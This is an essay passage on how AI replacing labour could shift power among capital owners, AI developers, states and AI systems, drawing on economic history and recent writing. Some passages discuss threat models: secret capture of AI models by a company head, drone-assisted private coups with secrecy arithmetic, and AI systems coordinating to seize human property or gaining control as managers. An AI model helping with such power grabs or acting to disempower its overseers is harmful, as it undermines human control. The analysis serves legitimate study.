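The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) how far ownership and control had separated. They examined the 200 largest American companies outside banking. In 44 per cent of them, no shareholder had a large enough stake to control the company, so the managers controlled it. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of 1 per cent of its stock. Thousands of shareholders who didn't know one another would have had to organise to replace the managers.

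Large shareholders are more common in other countries, and they can control much more than they own. Someone who owns 51 per cent of company A, which owns 51 per cent of B, which owns 51 per cent of C, can direct all three but owns only about 13 per cent of C. In *The network of global corporate control* (2011), Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston traced chains like this through 43,060 multinational companies, using 2007 data. They gave a majority shareholder full control of a company and weighted each company by its revenue. By this measure, 737 shareholders held 80 per cent of the control. A core of 147 companies, three-quarters of them financial, together held nearly 40 per cent and had almost full control over themselves.

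These figures show who could win shareholder votes, not who gives orders. Vitali and colleagues inferred control from shareholdings, and they knew of no study that established whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. Many of the largest holders were fund managers voting their clients' shares. Lehman Brothers, a bank among the top 50 in the 2007 data, went bankrupt the next year.

Index funds, which buy shares in every company in a stock index, separate ownership from control even further. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. The savers whose money they invest gain or lose with the share price but mostly don't vote. The managers have little reason to spend money on improving one company, because rival funds that own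 it would benefit too. But their votes can be decisive when another investor leads a campaign. In 2021 the three managers' support helped Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, win three of the oil company's 12 board seats.

Founders can control a company without owning most of it by keeping shares with extra votes, as Elon Musk did at SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has about 61 per cent of its votes. He controls the company, but it still has to obey the law and persuade people to work for it.

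### If capital replaces labour

The writer Rudolf Laine argues that AI will make capital far more powerful by removing the need to persuade people. Today, investors can easily buy machines but often struggle to hire exceptional people, because few investors can recognise such people and many exceptional people care more about a mission than about pay. For example, Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has launched far more rockets.

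If an AI system were as good as the best engineer, anyone who could pay for the computing power could run as many copies as they liked. Money would then buy results without human cooperation. Most people would also lose their main source of leverage, since a strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers. Clever newcomers could no longer beat rich incumbents, so whoever held capital when AI replaced labour would keep the advantage. The rich would gain what Bales calls power-to, but Laine adds that they would not necessarily gain power over other people, which Bales calls power-over, if liberal institutions stay strong.

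In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that as capital accumulated in the past, each extra unit earned less and workers earned more, which limited inequality. A third hammer, for example, is not much use to a worker with two hands. But once machines can do everything people do, extra machines stay useful, and nearly all income goes to their owners.

Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and both earn 20 per cent a year, but one reinvests 90 per cent of the return and the other only half. After 50 years the first is about 33 times as rich as the second. Owners also start with unequal fortunes. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households held 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households owned, and the poorer half held 1 per cent.

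All this depends on full automation. Trammell notes that if some important kinds of work still need people, demand for those people could rise so much that workers' share of income would grow.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that human owners would keep control even if they began with all the capital. Landed aristocrats once owned most of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. They seemed well placed to profit from industry, which needed huge investments, but within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. Millidge gives five reasons to expect the same of human owners in an economy of independent AI systems.

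1. The most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways. AI may create new kinds that today's owners do not hold.
2. Investors cannot easily buy a share of everything. Much of the growth comes from new private firms, some of which need little outside money.
3. Owners do not know how much a newcomer could afford to pay them. A landlord knew what a field would yield as a farm but not what a factory on it would earn, so the factory's owner kept much of the gain.
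4. Old holdings become a smaller part of a growing economy unless their owners capture all the growth.
5. Managers know more about a business than its shareholders do. Owners may therefore lose practical control to AI managers long before they lose ownership.

Britain's history supports him, but the change was slow and politics had a lot to do with it. In *Men of Property* (1981), the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the richest people in Britain until about 1880, roughly a century after industrialisation began. Cheap American grain then reduced farm rents. By then many workers could vote, and governments began to tax large estates more heavily. In 1909 the House of Lords, where the aristocracy sat, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Two years later the elected government forced through a law that ended the Lords' power to block budgets.

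Some aristocratic fortunes survived all this. The Duke of Westminster's family, which owns land in central London, is still worth about £10 billion. So the aristocracy lost its political control more completely than its wealth. The state also needed the people who displaced it, because they ran the factories, worked in them and fought in the wars. If AI did all the work, ordinary people would not have that advantage. The analogy is therefore better evidence that owners can lose power than that the public would gain it.

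A comment on Millidge's essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, objects that aristocrats were individuals, not a class with a shared interest in keeping others out of power. The same would be true of human owners in an AI economy. Each might earn more by giving an AI system more autonomy, even if owners would collectively lose control if they all did so.

### How quickly would owners lose their share?

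Millidge's fourth reason depends on arithmetic. Let s be the original owners' share of all capital, and suppose the total grows by a fraction g each round. The owners keep a fraction c of the growth on their own holdings, and newcomers get the rest of it. The newcomers also keep all the growth on what they already have. The owners' share becomes

s(1 + cg) / (1 + g).

The table assumes that the owners start with everything and that total capital doubles each round, so g = 1.

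| Growth the owners keep (c) | Share after 10 doublings | Doublings until they lose half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 138 |
| 90% | 60% | 13.5 |
| 50% | 6% | 2.4 |

The owners would lose influence while getting much richer. Even in the last row, they would be about 58 times richer than when they started, because ten doublings make the economy about 1,000 times larger.

The result is very different if the owners capture a fixed fraction c of all growth, including growth in newcomers' holdings. Their share is then (s + cg)/(1 + g), which approaches c as the economy grows. If c is 50 per cent, their share falls towards half but not below it.

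The owners' long-run share of capital depends on how much wealth flows back to them. Suppose they lose a fraction a of the growth on their holdings to newcomers, and the newcomers lose a fraction b of theirs to the owners. The owners' share then settles at b/(a + b). If a is 1 per cent, their share eventually falls almost to zero when b is zero, but settles at half when b is also 1 per cent.

The first assumption is more plausible in a lightly taxed market where AI systems own what they earn, because profits go to whoever owns the asset. It is still too pessimistic, since newcomers would pay the old owners something for land, electricity and loans. The second assumption requires a permanent claim, such as a tax, on wealth that other people or machines own, and only a government could enforce one. The owners' long-run share would therefore depend on the influence over a government that their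 capital was supposed to give them.

Both versions also assume that the newcomers are not the original owners' property, but AI systems still have no legal personality. Human fortunes turn over quickly. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), by Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu, found that only 34 of the people on Forbes's 1982 list of the 400 richest Americans were also on the 2014 list, though many had died. Trammell expects most of this turnover to end once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that existing investors own. Millidge's forecast depends on AI systems owning themselves, or controlling wealth through companies whose human owners no longer understand them.

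### Machines in place of hired people

Many limits on the power of the rich came from the people they had to hire. Mercenaries changed sides, researchers turned down enormous salaries, and front men could keep the money. A machine that reliably did what its owner wanted would remove this principal-agent problem.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets serve people fairly well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI replaces people in these roles, humans could lose influence even if no AI system plots against them. They add that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", would not take bribes or refuse orders on principle.

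Even an obedient AI system may obey someone other than the person paying for it. A rich customer who rents AI labour depends on the developer, which trains the system and can cut him off. In the discussion of the essay *On owning galaxies*, commenters disagree about whether the head of an AI company could secretly make its models serve him personally. One argues that he would need help from the researchers who train them, and that OpenAI's researchers have repeatedly quit and founded competitors. Another replies that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by giving key posts to loyal people. One of them quotes a scenario in which trillionaires still rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". Shareholders in an AI company might also own it without controlling it, as the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders did.

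Autonomous weapons would make a private coup easier to keep secret. If each recruit still carries a 2 per cent risk of exposing the plot, using drones to let five people do the work of 80 raises the chance of secrecy from 20 to 90 per cent. But the plotters would have to buy or build the drones without anyone noticing, and the government could have many more drones than they do.

Such weapons may help governments more than private owners. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused an order to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines might have carried out the order, which would have helped the officials who commanded them rather than a rich outsider.

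AI may also replace campaigners. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. An owner could hold millions of such conversations without recruiting anyone. But his opponents could use similar systems, and his would only reach people who were willing to talk to them. The effects might also fade, as they mostly did in Broockman and Kalla's experiment with Fox viewers.

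In the bottleneck model, AI adds little to a rich owner's power until it replaces the last human contribution. With 100 units of money, and with legitimacy at 30 units a point and organisation and skill at 3 each, an owner's power was about 2.7. Suppose machine labour reduces the price of organisation and skill to 0.1 each. The equation becomes 31.2x = 100, and power rises only to 3.2. If legitimacy also falls to 0.1, because machines can persuade people cheaply or force them to obey, power rises to 77.

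### States, territory and rival AI systems

Even machines that reliably followed their owner's orders would still have to be kept in data centres and factories on some state's territory. Officials there can cut off the electricity, and courts can order the police to seize the facilities.

Trammell expects fast growth to weaken this hold, because investors can put new capital elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries. One raises its taxes, so he reinvests all his returns in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the second country has twice as much of his capital as the first after about eight years. At 100 per cent, this takes about seven months. Trammell adds that some capital might move to international waters or outer space, beyond any country's jurisdiction. But the machines would still need protection from states that objected.

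Rival AI systems would also restrain an owner. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, suggests that power might be spread among so many AI companies and other institutions that no group could overthrow a government. Governments might also require AI systems to obey them rather than the companies that make them. He thinks democracies would then be fairly likely to tax the largest fortunes heavily. If anyone can buy the same machine labour, power depends on how much more of it someone can buy than his opponents, and a government that taxes the whole economy would start well ahead of most private owners.

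A government strong enough to protect the public from billionaires might still stop listening to the public. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to an oil state, which depends less on its citizens because it needs less of their tax money. If people lived on government payments, the state would also have leverage over them. Research on oil states is less conclusive than this comparison suggests. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. But those countries still needed human soldiers and officials, whom a state with advanced AI might be able to replace.

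Trammell thinks people could keep some power after their labour loses its value, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. A reader commenting on the essay replies that such viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and would give that state a reason to want fewer people moving about freely. The reply seems right, at least where machines already run the army and the government.

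### Whether property would survive without other power

Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that human shareholders' property would be insecure if they did no work, commanded no soldiers and had no influence over the government. Property, like money, is a claim, and he argues that enforcing it ultimately depends on a state's use of force. Economists who assume that property is stable are therefore making an assumption about who governs.

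Guive Assadi is more hopeful in *The case for AI property rights*. Like Barnett, he argues that AI systems that own property would not seize human property, because they would fear losing their own next. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could easily seize that wealth, but he thinks they don't mainly because doing so would destroy trust in property rights and collapse the economy. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, similarly proposes giving AI systems basic private-law rights.

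Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system becomes dominant, since it would have nobody to fear. It also fails if AI systems can coordinate well enough to rob humans without threatening one another. His proposal also has a drawback, because AI systems with property rights are the newcomers who dilute human owners' shares in Millidge's account. Humans might keep what they had while their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

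Japan's experience after 1945 suggests that owners with little political power can lose their property without the economic collapse Assadi predicts. Under American occupation, the government forced landlords to sell most of the farmland they rented out, then resold it to their tenants. Inflation soon made the landlords' compensation almost worthless. The share of farmland that tenants worked fell from about 46 per cent to about 10 per cent. A one-off tax also took up to 90 per cent of the largest fortunes. Yet from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s the economy grew by more than 9 per cent a year. The new owners trusted that they could keep their land, and the economy had not depended on the old landlords' work.
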